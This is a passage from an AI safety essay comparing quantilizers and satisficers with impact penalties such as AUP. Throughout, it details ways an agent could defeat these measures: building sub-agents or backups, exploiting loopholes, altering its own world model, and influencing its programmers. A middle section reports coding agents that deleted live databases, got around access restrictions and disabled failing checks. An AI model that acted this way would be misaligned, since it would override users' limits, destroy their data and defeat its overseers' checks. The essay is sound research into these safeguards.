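| Base distribution | 1.00 | 1/64 | 1 |
| Quantilize the pair | 1.67 | 1/8 | 8 times |
| Quantilize each game | 1.88 | 1 | 64 times |

Quantilizing the two games together keeps to the eightfold limit but earns fewer points. If the agent quantilizes n decisions separately, the worst-case factor is (1/q)ⁿ, so the difference grows quickly with n. In 100 of these games with q = 0.1, an agent that quantilizes each game separately averages 95 points and could multiply the expected harm by 10¹⁰⁰. An agent that quantilizes all 100 games together can multiply it by at most ten, but averages only about 55 points, compared with 50 for choosing at random. Designers who want to keep the original guarantee over a long series of decisions therefore have to give up most of the improvement over choosing at random.

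This problem would go away if we assumed that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision. The expected harm from each decision rises at most 1/q-fold, so the expected total would too. The assumption fails in the two games because the harm depends on both numbers together.

Taylor's example of a stock trader shows how badly the assumption can fail. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each option a 50% chance. Another computer happens to record a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, that computer runs the record as a program.

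An AI that trades could time its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, without making any single trade more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. A trader acting at random would produce that exact sequence with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000. The limit on each trade would keep the AI at most twice as harmful as the random trader only if the harms of separate trades added up.

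Taylor points out that quantilizing each trade separately would not lead to this outcome, and suspects that doing so is usually harmless. That seems right if the agent scores each trade by its immediate profit. But given two options with a 50% chance each, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the higher-scoring one, as a maximizer would. If its scores also reflected what happens after the millionth trade, it would in effect choose the best of all possible sequences, however unusual it was.

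Each trade changes almost nothing by itself, so an impact measure calculated only one step ahead would probably not detect the plan. A stepwise baseline combined with a long simulation of the future would assign nearly all of the penalty to the last trade, because the program never runs without that trade. An inaction baseline would also work, since it compares the outcome with a world in which the AI never traded. Both methods depend on predicting what the other computer will do with its record.

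Gradual harm is easier to handle. A thousand actions that each produce a little waste might all satisfy a limit on impact per action, but a budget for the total penalty, as in the early formulation of AUP, would eventually run out.

### Harm by delegation

A mild agent can also build something that optimizes hard. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so the expected score is at least as high with a maximizer in charge. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could therefore also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the strategy. This may be the simpler route for an agent that can easily rewrite itself.

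One commenter described a game show in which a satisficer can reach its target, an expected total of nine paperclips, only by rewriting itself. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it turns those down, it gets ten. The satisficer knows it would accept the nine, because nine meets its target, so its expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten, for an expected total of (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so the satisficer has to become a maximizer before the toss. An agent that commits to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine, but then it already behaves like a maximizer here.

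Other commenters thought that satisficers had reasons to stay satisficers: one that already meets its target gains nothing by changing, and one that expects resistance may prefer modest demands to taking over the world. These reasons hold in some situations, but the satisficing rule itself doesn't favour staying a satisficer. Another commenter thought the more likely danger was that a satisficer might build a machine to gather as many resources as possible, which could keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had met its target.

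An agent that counts only its own effort may also build the helper, because that could take less effort than doing the job itself. The helper need not be a complete new agent. GreaterWrong points out that at many steps in a decision process, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* found a modest form of delegation in practice. Agents set up scheduled jobs and background programs to make a change last. These are more like thermostats than maximizers, but they kept running without further effort from the agent.

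A quantilizer has less reason than a satisficer to delegate to a maximizer, because a high score alone doesn't make a quantilizer likely to choose an action. MIRI explains that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives a one in ten billion chance of launching an unrestricted maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer will launch it with a chance of at most one in a hundred million, however well the maximizer would score.

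This reply assumes that delegation is rare in the base distribution. That was easier to assume in 2015 than it is now, when developers routinely hand work to AI agents. In a base distribution drawn from recent human behaviour, starting an agent and giving it the goal might be one of the most common actions.

The reply also works only if dangerous delegation looks different from harmless delegation. Running a script is an ordinary action, even if the script contains a maximizer. An agent that quantilizes each step separately might also assemble a maximizer from steps that are each common.

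AUP would penalize a helper that works on the agent's behalf, because it increases what the agent can achieve, but could miss a helper that ignores the agent and leaves the agent's options unchanged. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would penalize a helper only if the helper would put some states out of reach. Measuring changes to the whole world against an inaction baseline would cover the helper's later effects, but only as far as someone can predict them.

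### Damage by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Hard optimization seems to have played little part in recent cases of AI agents destroying data during ordinary tasks. One case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting company Railway.

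The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and used an access token it had found. Some of these details come from the chatbot's account, which may not be accurate. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

The harmful step was one easy command that took no extensive search to find. Still, the agent used the token instead of reporting the problem, which suggests that it was too determined to finish, and a milder agent might have stopped there. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

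Other cases look like plain mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only some of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus. Deleting pages would not raise any sensible score for renumbering them, so this does not look like excessive optimization.

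*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. That agent probably wasn't optimizing hard. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a similar allegation about Claude Code. The alleged rate, more than 460 files a second, shows how fast an agent can carry out a command but is not evidence that it searched hard for one.

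*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 547 safety failures that users of coding tools reported on GitHub. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss. The most common contributing factor, in 244 cases, was that the agent put its main task ahead of the user's restrictions. In one case, a user told an agent to only add new code, but it changed a configuration file and the system failed to start.

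Qu and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. They report that this destroyed more than 1,200 records. The agent went beyond its authority, but an agent can do that without searching for an extreme plan.

The GitHub reports contain some better evidence of agents trying too hard. In 100 incidents, agents got around access restrictions, in one case by navigating out of the directory they had permission to use. In 13, they hid an error instead of fixing it, for example by disabling the check that had failed. An agent that accepted failure more readily would have avoided some of these incidents. But users' reports can't show how an agent chose its plan, or how often such failures happen across all the tasks agents perform.

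Experiments by Qu and colleagues suggest that instructions and permissions strongly affect how often agents overstep what the user authorized. When they removed an explicit statement of that authorization, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1%. OpenHands, a product that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. Stopping to ask could count as a form of mildness, though it works by bringing in a person who knows what the files are for rather than by weakening the search.

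Qu and colleagues define an overeager action as one that the user has not authorized and that either changes something or reads sensitive data. The part about changes resembles an impact measure that counts only unauthorized changes. Most impact measures would not count reading sensitive data, because reading a password file, for example, does not change it.

An impact penalty could have prevented many of the deletions, but only if it used accurate information. In the case Antipov describes, the agent mistook the live database for a test one, so a penalty based on the agent's beliefs would probably have been small with any baseline. A separate program could have applied relative reachability correctly if it checked which database the command would affect and how much the backups covered.

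The choice of measure would have mattered more in another of the GitHub cases, where an agent set up an expensive business-grade database for a 35-megabyte dataset. Six months later, the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Relative reachability would hardly have penalized the agent's choice, since the agent could have cancelled the service at any time. AUP might have penalized it, because AUP also penalizes unnecessary gains in what an agent can do, such as having a database far larger than the task requires.

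## When does an agent built for low impact still optimize dangerously?

An impact penalty changes an agent's objective, but the agent still maximizes it. Suppose the agent maximizes u − μR, where R is measured impact and μ = 100. A painted car adds 1 point to u, and an ordinary paint job has an R of 0.001, so the total is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A plan that lowers R to 0.0001 scores 0.99, and one that lowers it to 0.00001 scores 0.999. The agent has as much reason to pursue these small gains as an ordinary maximizer has to keep increasing its certainty that its car is pink. It can lower R by changing less, but also by taking control of things that would otherwise change or by exploiting a flaw in the measure.

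### Holding the world still

Arbital describes an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, where impact is the expected distance between the actual world and the world in which the AI did nothing. A cure lowers the death rate, so the AI might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it would have been. It might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done otherwise. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. Arbital calls the motive behind such plans a stasis incentive. A project like this lowers the measured impact only if it removes more change than its own machinery adds, but designers can't easily rule out in advance that it would.

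The incentive can also build up over several tasks. For example, nanomachines in the paint could quietly set up the weather-control system during the first task so that later tasks disturb the weather less. An AI that plans across tasks also has a reason to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact or approve more of its side effects.

Naiff and Goel point out that the agent calculates its impact with its own model of the world, so it could alter the model until the predicted impact is low. They consider the incentive to do this stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a false prediction of low impact also frees the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem.

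A badly chosen penalty formula can make an agent neglect its task and optimize only for low impact. Arbital describes a proposed penalty whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, which would make the penalty enormous. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a 10¹⁵-point penalty lowers the agent's expected score by 1,000 points, which far outweighs a task worth 1 point, so the agent would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities even smaller.

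Mild optimization deals well with most of these plans. A satisficer that accepts any total above 0.85 can stop at the ordinary paint job, which scores 0.9. Its rule would also permit the galaxy-wide plan, but a quantilizer would be very unlikely to choose that plan, since people hardly ever do a job that way. Mild optimization works less well against influencing the programmers. People often ask for easier assignments or play down a side effect when they describe a plan, so a base distribution drawn from human behaviour would include both. If the score rewards these behaviours, a quantilizer will do them more often than people do.

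### Loopholes in the measure

Arbital observes that the more a perfect impact measure would restrict an agent, the more the agent gains from a "nearest unblocked strategy", a plan close to the forbidden one that gets around the actual measure. Suppose the forbidden plan would score 1 without the penalty. If the best honest plan scores 0.95, a loophole gains the agent 0.05. If a stricter penalty lowers the best honest plan's score to 0.5, the same loophole gains it 0.5.

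Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes in their billions of variables to be rare, because a plan with a large hidden impact would have to satisfy all those constraints at once. But they acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to any values it liked, so the measure has to stop the AI before it takes control. They also warn that researchers who fix loopholes one by one will stop when they can no longer think of reasons why the idea is unsafe, which may happen before it is safe.

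Turner's 2018 TurnTrout post about AUP lists several ways an agent could game that measure. For example, the agent could build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and feeds the agent observations that keep its measured abilities constant. Or it could delay an impact until after the period that the penalty covers. Turner proposes intent verification, which adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its own goal than doing nothing would. Since the whole task is worth at most 1, the agent would never take such an action. An agent without an impact penalty has no reason to hide its impact, so steps that serve only to hide it should fail the test.

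Intent verification works best when it checks very small actions. If a single action is as large as "go to the store and buy food", the agent could combine a useful step with an evasive one and still pass the check. Turner suggested ways around this but left the question open.

Mildness makes an agent less likely to find a loophole, but it doesn't help if ordinary plans already exploit that loophole. For example, Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the penalty favours a toxic reaction. If that reaction is standard in the industry, a mild agent may well choose it too.

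### Backup AIs

Some impact measures give a misleadingly low number when more than one AI is involved. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing the problem of the backup AI. Two AIs share a job, and if either does nothing, the other does all of it. Each AI compares the actual result with what would have happened without its own contribution, and finds almost no difference. Suppose the job changes the world by 100 units, but the result would differ by only 1 unit if either AI stayed idle. Each AI then has a measured impact of 1, even though their combined impact is 100.

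An agent might also create this situation itself. If it builds a backup during one task, and the two together take the same steps the agent would have taken alone, the backup adds no measured impact. During the next task, each has a backup and can do a great deal with almost no penalty. Designers could make the agent consider these later effects when deciding whether to build the backup. But it would then be managing its impact across tasks, which brings back the incentives to control the weather and influence the programmers.

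Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a related problem, in which many low-impact AIs have a large impact in total. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, much as they do with the two AIs that aim a laser at an asteroid. This should also help with backups. If an AI considers only worlds in which its partner was never switched on, nobody else would do the job in those worlds, so the full impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein call their proposal a patch for one particular issue.

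Mildness might stop an agent from building a backup, although keeping a spare is common engineering practice. If the operators installed the backup themselves, the two AIs can benefit from it without any search. Mildness then does not correct the misleading measurement, and only makes either AI less likely to use its freedom for something extreme.

### When every action counts as a large change

A penalty can also fail because it is the same for every plan. Suppose R depends on how many things in the world the agent influences. Even a twitch of a thumb has a minute gravitational effect on atoms on the other side of the galaxy, so any action at all has the maximum impact. Let R be 1 for every action and 0 for doing nothing, and suppose that painting the car with a brush has a 0.999 chance of success, while self-copying nanomachines have a 0.9999 chance:

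| | Brush | Nanomachines | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0 | Nanomachines |
| μ = 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.4999 | 0 | Nanomachines |
| μ = 2 | −1.001 | −1.0001 | 0 | Do nothing |

No value of μ makes the agent choose the brush. The penalty has saturated, so it can still stop the agent from acting but can't affect which action the agent takes.

Measures that count the size of each change have the same problem in chaotic systems, where small differences soon become large ones. Almost anything the agent does will eventually change the positions of air molecules around the planet, so causing a hurricane on purpose adds little to the measured impact. Lindner and colleagues conclude that in such an environment the agent either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent harm. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting detailed consequences,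 but they advise against limiting its predictions because it needs them to avoid side effects.

Testing might not reveal the failure. According to Arbital, a less capable AI may have a simple model of the world in which its actions affect only a few things, so the penalty works as intended during training. If the AI later learns enough physics to realize that everything it does affects everything else, the penalty stops distinguishing between plans, possibly after the AI has become too intelligent for people to shut down.

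Armstrong and Levinstein's rule counts only predictable changes, so it would count a planned hurricane but not an unforeseeable one. One worry raised on Arbital is that this would let an AI release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. But a measure that included the expected number of victims would register the poison, because that number would rise even if nobody could predict who the victims would be. Lindner and colleagues favoured comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned the idea into a concrete method.

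Mild optimization helps most when the impact penalty is saturated. If the agent still acts at that point, the penalty in effect no longer restrains it, so any remaining protection has to come from a limit on its optimization. A quantilizer's bound holds whether or not the penalty works, so the nanomachines would remain rare if they were rare in the base distribution.

### Does measuring ability avoid these problems?

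Turner argued in the 2018 post that many of these difficulties come from defining impact as effects on the world. An AUP agent with a stepwise baseline has no old state to restore and no way to cancel earlier penalties, so it has no general reason to freeze its surroundings or make people behave as if it had never acted.

AUP should also handle chaos better, because its penalty can still distinguish between plans. A change in the weather moves an enormous number of molecules but leaves most goals about as achievable as before, whereas turning the planet into pink cars would change how achievable they are.

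The agent still has some incentives to manage its penalty. If it expects people to react to its plan in a way that would increase the penalty, it can act beforehand to soften their reaction. Turner hoped that intent verification would prevent this.

AUP may also be too strict. A commenter on TurnTrout's LessWrong post imagined a case where people are used to the small reference action that sets the unit of impact, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. The agent might then be unable to do anything useful. The same commenter pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy nearly all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure.

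Turner also claimed that AUP would penalize an agent about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself. In 2020 Armstrong showed that this is often false.

### Armstrong's sub-agent argument

A sub-agent is a separate agent that the first agent builds. Armstrong's *Appendix* describes a robot in a long corridor that has to get to a blue button. Along the corridor are alcoves with glowing squares, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers give the robot one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square, and its ability to press the red button rises if it moves closer and falls if it moves away. With a large enough AUP penalty on these changes, the robot zigzags along the corridor, always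 two moves from a glowing square, and reaches the blue button without gaining the power to teleport, as the designers intended.

If there are spare parts nearby, the robot can build a second robot without changing its own distance from the glowing squares, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty. The second robot walks to a glowing square, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. If the first robot has to be there itself, the second can carry it.

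The first robot's ability would rise if it could ask its powerful helper for an immediate trip to the red button. So the helper commits to taking two turns to fulfill any such request. The first robot never asks, but because it could, its measured ability stays about the same.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer treatment, includes a second gridworld that shows what an agent gains by building a sub-agent. The agent starts eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty if it gets any closer. The direct route to its goal takes nine moves but passes the button, and a detour takes 28. If each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, the agent gets about 0.75 of the full reward by taking the detour. If it instead spends five turns building a sub-agent and sends it along the direct route, it gets about 0.87. The agent incurs no penalty because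 it stays eight moves from the button while the sub-agent passes it. Building the sub-agent earns more than the detour if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

This works only if the agent gives up some control. If the sub-agent would obey when the agent shouted "go south", the agent would in effect be one move from the red button. The penalty would also apply if the sub-agent's route ran over the red button, because the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. So in this example, a limit on what the agent could do becomes a weaker limit on what the sub-agent actually does.

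To fix this by counting the sub-agent's abilities as well, designers would first have to define a sub-agent. Armstrong notes that a boulder rolling towards the blue button would work just as well as a sub-agent. It is hard to say what a boulder could achieve if it pursued a different goal.

The sub-agent is the clearest example of a general problem. AUP's penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting those actions. If it made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn towards the button. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building anything.

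Armstrong concludes that sub-agents let an agent become more powerful than the penalty is meant to allow, but not less powerful. Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, so sub-agents undermine it less than they undermine AUP. It is still a weak defence, because a very powerful agent can change a great deal while keeping its options open, as Naiff and Goel point out. A measure based on the state of the world avoids the sub-agent loophole because it counts a change no matter which agent caused it.

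### Replies to the argument

One commenter on Armstrong's post considered removing the comparison with inaction from the formula. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from sub-agents.

In a 2020 post on TurnTrout, Turner responded by dropping the auxiliary goals and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. Turner reasoned that agents usually seek power for the sake of their own goals. A sub-agent that kept the new penalty at zero would also have to keep the agent from getting any better at achieving its own goal, which removes the main reason to build the sub-agent. When Turner tested the new penalty in the off-switch game, the agent disabled the switch only if λ was 0.125 or less, whereas an earlier version had done so for any λ up to 1.

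The drawback of this change is that the new penalty measures gains in power more than side effects. Breaking a vase, for example, doesn't usually make an agent better at achieving its own goal, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for it.

It also leaves a loophole involving time. A reader of Turner's 2018 post described an agent that can seize control in 100 steps. Normally, each step of the plan brings control closer than a pause would, so the penalty applies. But suppose the agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses at some point. It then needs 101 steps whether it pauses once or works straight through and is delayed. Acting and pausing therefore lead to the same result at every step, so the penalty is zero.

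Armstrong described a sub-agent that also undermines Turner's new penalty. If the agent finishes building the sub-agent on schedule, the sub-agent delays the agent for one turn before pursuing the goal. If the agent finishes a turn late, the sub-agent starts pursuing the goal at once. Turner basically agreed that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions, and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. Turner wrote that critics had declared AUP doomed before, and each time the problem turned out to be a fixable design choice. But Turner conceded that none of the improvements had fixed this one, which is some evidence that it is harder.

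A quantilizer would probably avoid a plan this contrived, because engineers rarely build machines that hold up their makers for exactly one turn. Ordinary delegation to another AI agent is more worrying, because it is also the weak point that GreaterWrong identifies in mild optimization. Mild optimization therefore makes the sub-agent loophole less likely to matter but doesn't close it.

### Harm within the budget

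Even a flawless impact measure limits only how much an agent changes the world, so an agent with a bad goal can still do small-scale harm. For example, an agent that has to keep a company's complaints inbox empty could delete a single report of faulty brakes. Turner acknowledged in 2018 that a safe measure might leave people with very intelligent agents that do small bad things instead of big ones. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value.

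A more capable agent can do more with the same impact budget. Turner expected that giving an agent a solar system's worth of computing power would leave its budget about the same, but might let it make several times as many paperclips within that budget. If the agent's goal is harmful, the harm it can do within its budget should grow in the same way.

AUP could also encourage concealment. It penalizes actions that change the probability that people will switch the agent off. Turner hoped this would make the agent avoid anything people might disapprove of, but recognized that it would still do small bad things, though only when it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

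Small harms can also add up. In a comment that Turner quotes on TurnTrout, Paul Christiano describes a future in which AI makes the world change faster and faster, while people understand less of what is happening and come to depend on AI to make progress. This could go wrong over months or years without any AI having an unexpectedly large impact. Christiano wanted AI to help with tasks such as negotiating agreements and improving institutions, and asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than these intended ones. Limiting each agent's impact doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't limit the total impact or specify which direction the change should take.

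Mild optimization would help with part of the problem. If an agent's goal rewards harm, a maximizer looks for the most harmful use of each unit of its impact budget, while a quantilizer picks a more ordinary action. But deleting messages is an ordinary way to empty an inbox, so a quantilizer might still do it, and the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes doesn't require any agent to optimize especially hard.

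Some more recent work gives impact measures a smaller role. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a version of AUP as one of five separate parts of an agent's objective, alongside deference to people, preserving access to the off-switch, truthfulness and a bounded task reward.

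## Can either limit stand in for the other?

Each limit can partly stand in for the other. A quantilizer's expected impact is at most a fixed multiple of its base distribution's, and an AUP penalty discourages an agent from gaining more power than its task requires. But the quantilizer's bound is large if the base distribution's impact is large, and an agent that never gains power can still use everything it started with. How much the two limits overlap depends mostly on what "optimization" means.

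### From mild optimization to low impact

The 1/q bound on a quantilizer's expected cost holds for any cost that is never negative. Putting an impact measure R in place of the cost gives

expected impact of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected impact of the base distribution.

AUP and relative reachability both qualify as R, since neither can be negative. R doesn't need an upper limit either, which helps because Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately set none for their measure. The bound holds for all such measures at once, so the designers don't have to choose one.

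The bound doesn't depend on the sharp cutoff. Ties aside, a quantilizer gives a weight of 1 to the top fraction and 0 to everything else. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, considers any agent that multiplies each base probability by a weight and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The same bound holds for such an agent if q is the average weight under the base distribution divided by the largest weight.

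Suppose that painting a car with a brush has an impact of 1, using a spray gun 2, hiring a professional 3, and releasing self-copying nanomachines a million. In the earlier example, people chose these methods 80%, 15%, 4.99% and 0.01% of the time, so their average impact is about 101, nearly all of it from the nanomachines. A 0.2-quantilizer averages about 502, just under the limit of five times the human average. It releases the nanomachines in one run out of 2,000, and its impact in the other runs is 2 or 3. An impact penalty that allowed at most 10 units would rule out the nanomachines in every run, provided the agent predicted their effects correctly.

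Designers can get a more informative guarantee by setting R to 1 for actions with an impact above 10 units and to 0 for the rest. The chance of exceeding 10 units then rises at most fivefold, here from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the bound still doesn't cap the impact itself.

The bound is also relative, so a quantilizer that learned dam-building from people would flood valleys as they do. And if the measure has saturated, the bound allows anything. In a discussion of the 2023 post, Gillen argues that impact measures address only a particularly bad symptom of Goodhart's law, while soft optimization addresses the cause. That seems right for plans that only a strong search would find, but soft optimization wouldn't prevent the flooding, because finding that plan doesn't take a strong search.

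Finally, the bound covers only one decision at a time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the method to choosing a whole policy, in a model where an agent acts repeatedly in a world with a finite number of states.

### Using "do nothing" as the base

GreaterWrong describes a version of the quantilizer that comes closer to a low-impact agent. Its base distribution consists of the outcomes that could follow if the agent did nothing (a null action). With q = 0.2, an outcome that would have had a one-in-a-trillion chance without the agent has at most a five-in-a-trillion chance with it. According to GreaterWrong, such an agent will avoid narrowing the range of possible futures too much, even when doing so could earn it a very high score.

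Still, this agent can make an unlikely event certain. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of winning an election. A 0.2-quantilizer that prefers this candidate could raise the chance to 100%, which is exactly a fivefold increase. An impact measure that compared the two probabilities would register a difference of 0.8, close to the maximum of 1.

The null action can also make the agent too timid. According to GreaterWrong, a quantilizer would probably fall short of good long-term outcomes if they are very improbable under the status quo, and impact measures have a similar problem if they count good long-term outcomes as high impact.

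A quantilizer can also seek power. Suppose one road leads to a single outcome and another leads to nine, and the base distribution gives all ten outcomes the same probability. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top tenth, which here is the one outcome its goal ranks highest. If the goal ranks the outcomes at random, that outcome lies on the second road nine times out of ten, so the agent usually takes the road with more options, as a maximizer would. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes quantilizing in its analysis of "retargetable" decision rules, whose choices can be redirected by changing the goal. Under fairly general conditions, such rules tend to seek power for most goals. AUP directly discourages power-seeking.

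### From low impact to mild optimization

Because AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, it discourages an agent from gathering resources or disabling its off-switch. In a 2018 example from Turner, an agent has three auxiliary goals. It can fully achieve each of them if it stays on and none of them if people switch it off, which it expects with 95% probability. Disabling the switch would raise its expected score on each goal from 0.05 to 1, an average change of 0.95. With a reference unit of 0.5 and a budget of one unit, the scaled penalty is 1.9. The whole task is worth at most 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

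Turner conjectured that AUP would also strongly discourage general self-improvement. An agent that installs a powerful all-purpose planning algorithm gets better at nearly everything, while one that tunes a program for painting cars gets better at little else. Turner therefore expected an AUP agent to make only the small improvements its task required. If so, AUP would help with the main weakness of mild optimization, which is that a mild agent may rewrite itself as a maximizer.

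But the formula makes this kind of growth hard to count. It defines the agent's ability as the score it could get if it pursued a goal as well as possible. This assumes the agent already plans perfectly, so its planning can't improve. Faster hardware might still count, because it could let the agent do more in each time step, but a better search algorithm might not. Turner acknowledged that the reasons for expecting a heavy penalty on self-improvement were informal and that the setup didn't allow a formal treatment. A practical program would have to estimate these scores, and its estimates might or might not reflect an improvement in the agent's planning.

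Even if the conjecture is right, AUP limits how much an agent's capability grows, but not how hard the agent uses the capability it has. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing, so any ability the agent has in both cases cancels out. An agent that starts with a data centre is not penalised for having it. It could run the data centre for a month in search of the highest-scoring plan, and the penalty would stay close to zero as long as the work left its options about the same.

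Turner suggested that AUP might also restrain the search. Thinking takes energy, so an agent that understood itself as part of the physical world would count further deliberation as having an impact. It might then replace "find the best possible plan" with a somewhat milder rule. Turner expected the result to be an improvement if the agent made this change properly, but admitted that it could be problematic and that it was unclear how to reason about it. AUP might also restrain only very long searches this way, because comparing a few million more plans takes little energy next to most physical tasks.

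Turner also asked whether designers could raise the measured impact of activities related to optimization. That might work, but they would then need a way to recognize and measure those activities, which is the original problem of mild optimization. Turner had at first suspected that low impact and mild optimization were the same problem. By the 2018 proposal, Turner no longer believed this but still found it plausible that a single idea underlay both.

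### High impact as overfitting

Turner's case for AUP rests on a comparison with overfitting in machine learning. A model overfits when it matches the quirks of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Similarly, an agent with an incomplete goal can arrange the world so thoroughly around that goal that the world becomes useless for anything else, as in the extreme example of a planet covered in pink cars. A close fit would do no harm if the training data were a perfect guide to future data, and a world arranged around the agent's goal would do no harm if that goal perfectly captured what people want.

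Engineers reduce overfitting with regularization, often by penalizing complicated models. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* extends the comparison between regularization and impact penalties. In ridge regression, a standard statistical method, the penalty grows with the squares of the model's parameters, which is mathematically equivalent to assuming in advance that the parameters are probably small. An impact penalty could likewise represent doubt about whether the agent has the right goal, and designers could reduce the penalty as evidence accumulates. In the essay's example, an AI that is still learning what people value does the laundry and the dishes, and only much later becomes the CEO of a company.

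Ridge regression helps to explain why an impact penalty doesn't make an agent mild. The penalty produces a less extreme model, but the program still finds the exact minimum of its penalized objective. Similarly, AUP's penalty can reduce an agent's impact without making the agent optimize any less hard.

Early stopping, which Taylor and colleagues count as a crude form of mild optimization, limits the search. For some simple models, it gives nearly the same result as ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters. This is because each training step moves the parameters only slightly, so a short search can't move them far. An agent's effort and impact would be linked in the same way if each unit of effort could change the world only slightly. But the link is unreliable in practice, because a single command can delete a database.

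Turner has since added a warning to the 2018 proposal, which assumes that reward functions specify the goals agents pursue. Turner now considers this a misconception, since rewards in training mainly shape how an agent's network develops. The comparison with overfitting therefore applies more clearly to an agent that plans with an explicit goal than to one whose goals emerged from training.

### Optimization as improbability

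In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable an outcome as good as the actual one would be if nothing were optimizing for it. By this definition, the two limits are similar because both compare the actual world with one in which the agent had no effect. His *Optimization* (2008) also links them, arguing that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future towards outcomes it prefers can't do humanity much good or harm.

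The connection is closest for a quantilizer that uses the null action as its base, because one setting, q, then controls both the average optimization power and one kind of impact. Suppose there are a great many possible outcomes, ranked by the agent's preferences, and the outcome of doing nothing is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Doing nothing then scores about 1.4 bits of optimization power on average, by chance. A quantilizer whose outcome always falls in the top fraction q of the ranking averages log₂(1/q) bits more, which is about 2.3 bits when q = 0.2. That value of q also prevents any outcome from becoming more than five times as likely as it would be if the agent did nothing.

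The two are still not identical, because Yudkowsky's measure depends only on how highly the agent ranks the outcome. Suppose the owner of a car had a 50% chance of getting it painted pink anyway, and the agent cares only that at least one car is pink. If the agent fills the galaxies with pink cars, it values the result no more than the owner's paint job. Half of the default outcomes are at least as good by its ranking, so the result scores only 1 bit. A cap on optimization power would permit this, but a quantilizer based on the null action would make it very unlikely, because its limit applies to the whole outcome, not just the part the agent cares about.

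A highly improbable outcome may also change very little. Suppose someone tosses 30 coins onto a table, and an agent turns some of them over to produce a particular sequence of heads and tails. The sequence had a chance of about one in a billion, so the agent scores 30 bits, but hardly anything else is different. An impact measure based on people's options would allow the agent to arrange the coins. A 0.2-quantilizer based on the null action would almost never produce the sequence, since it could raise the chance to only about five in a billion.

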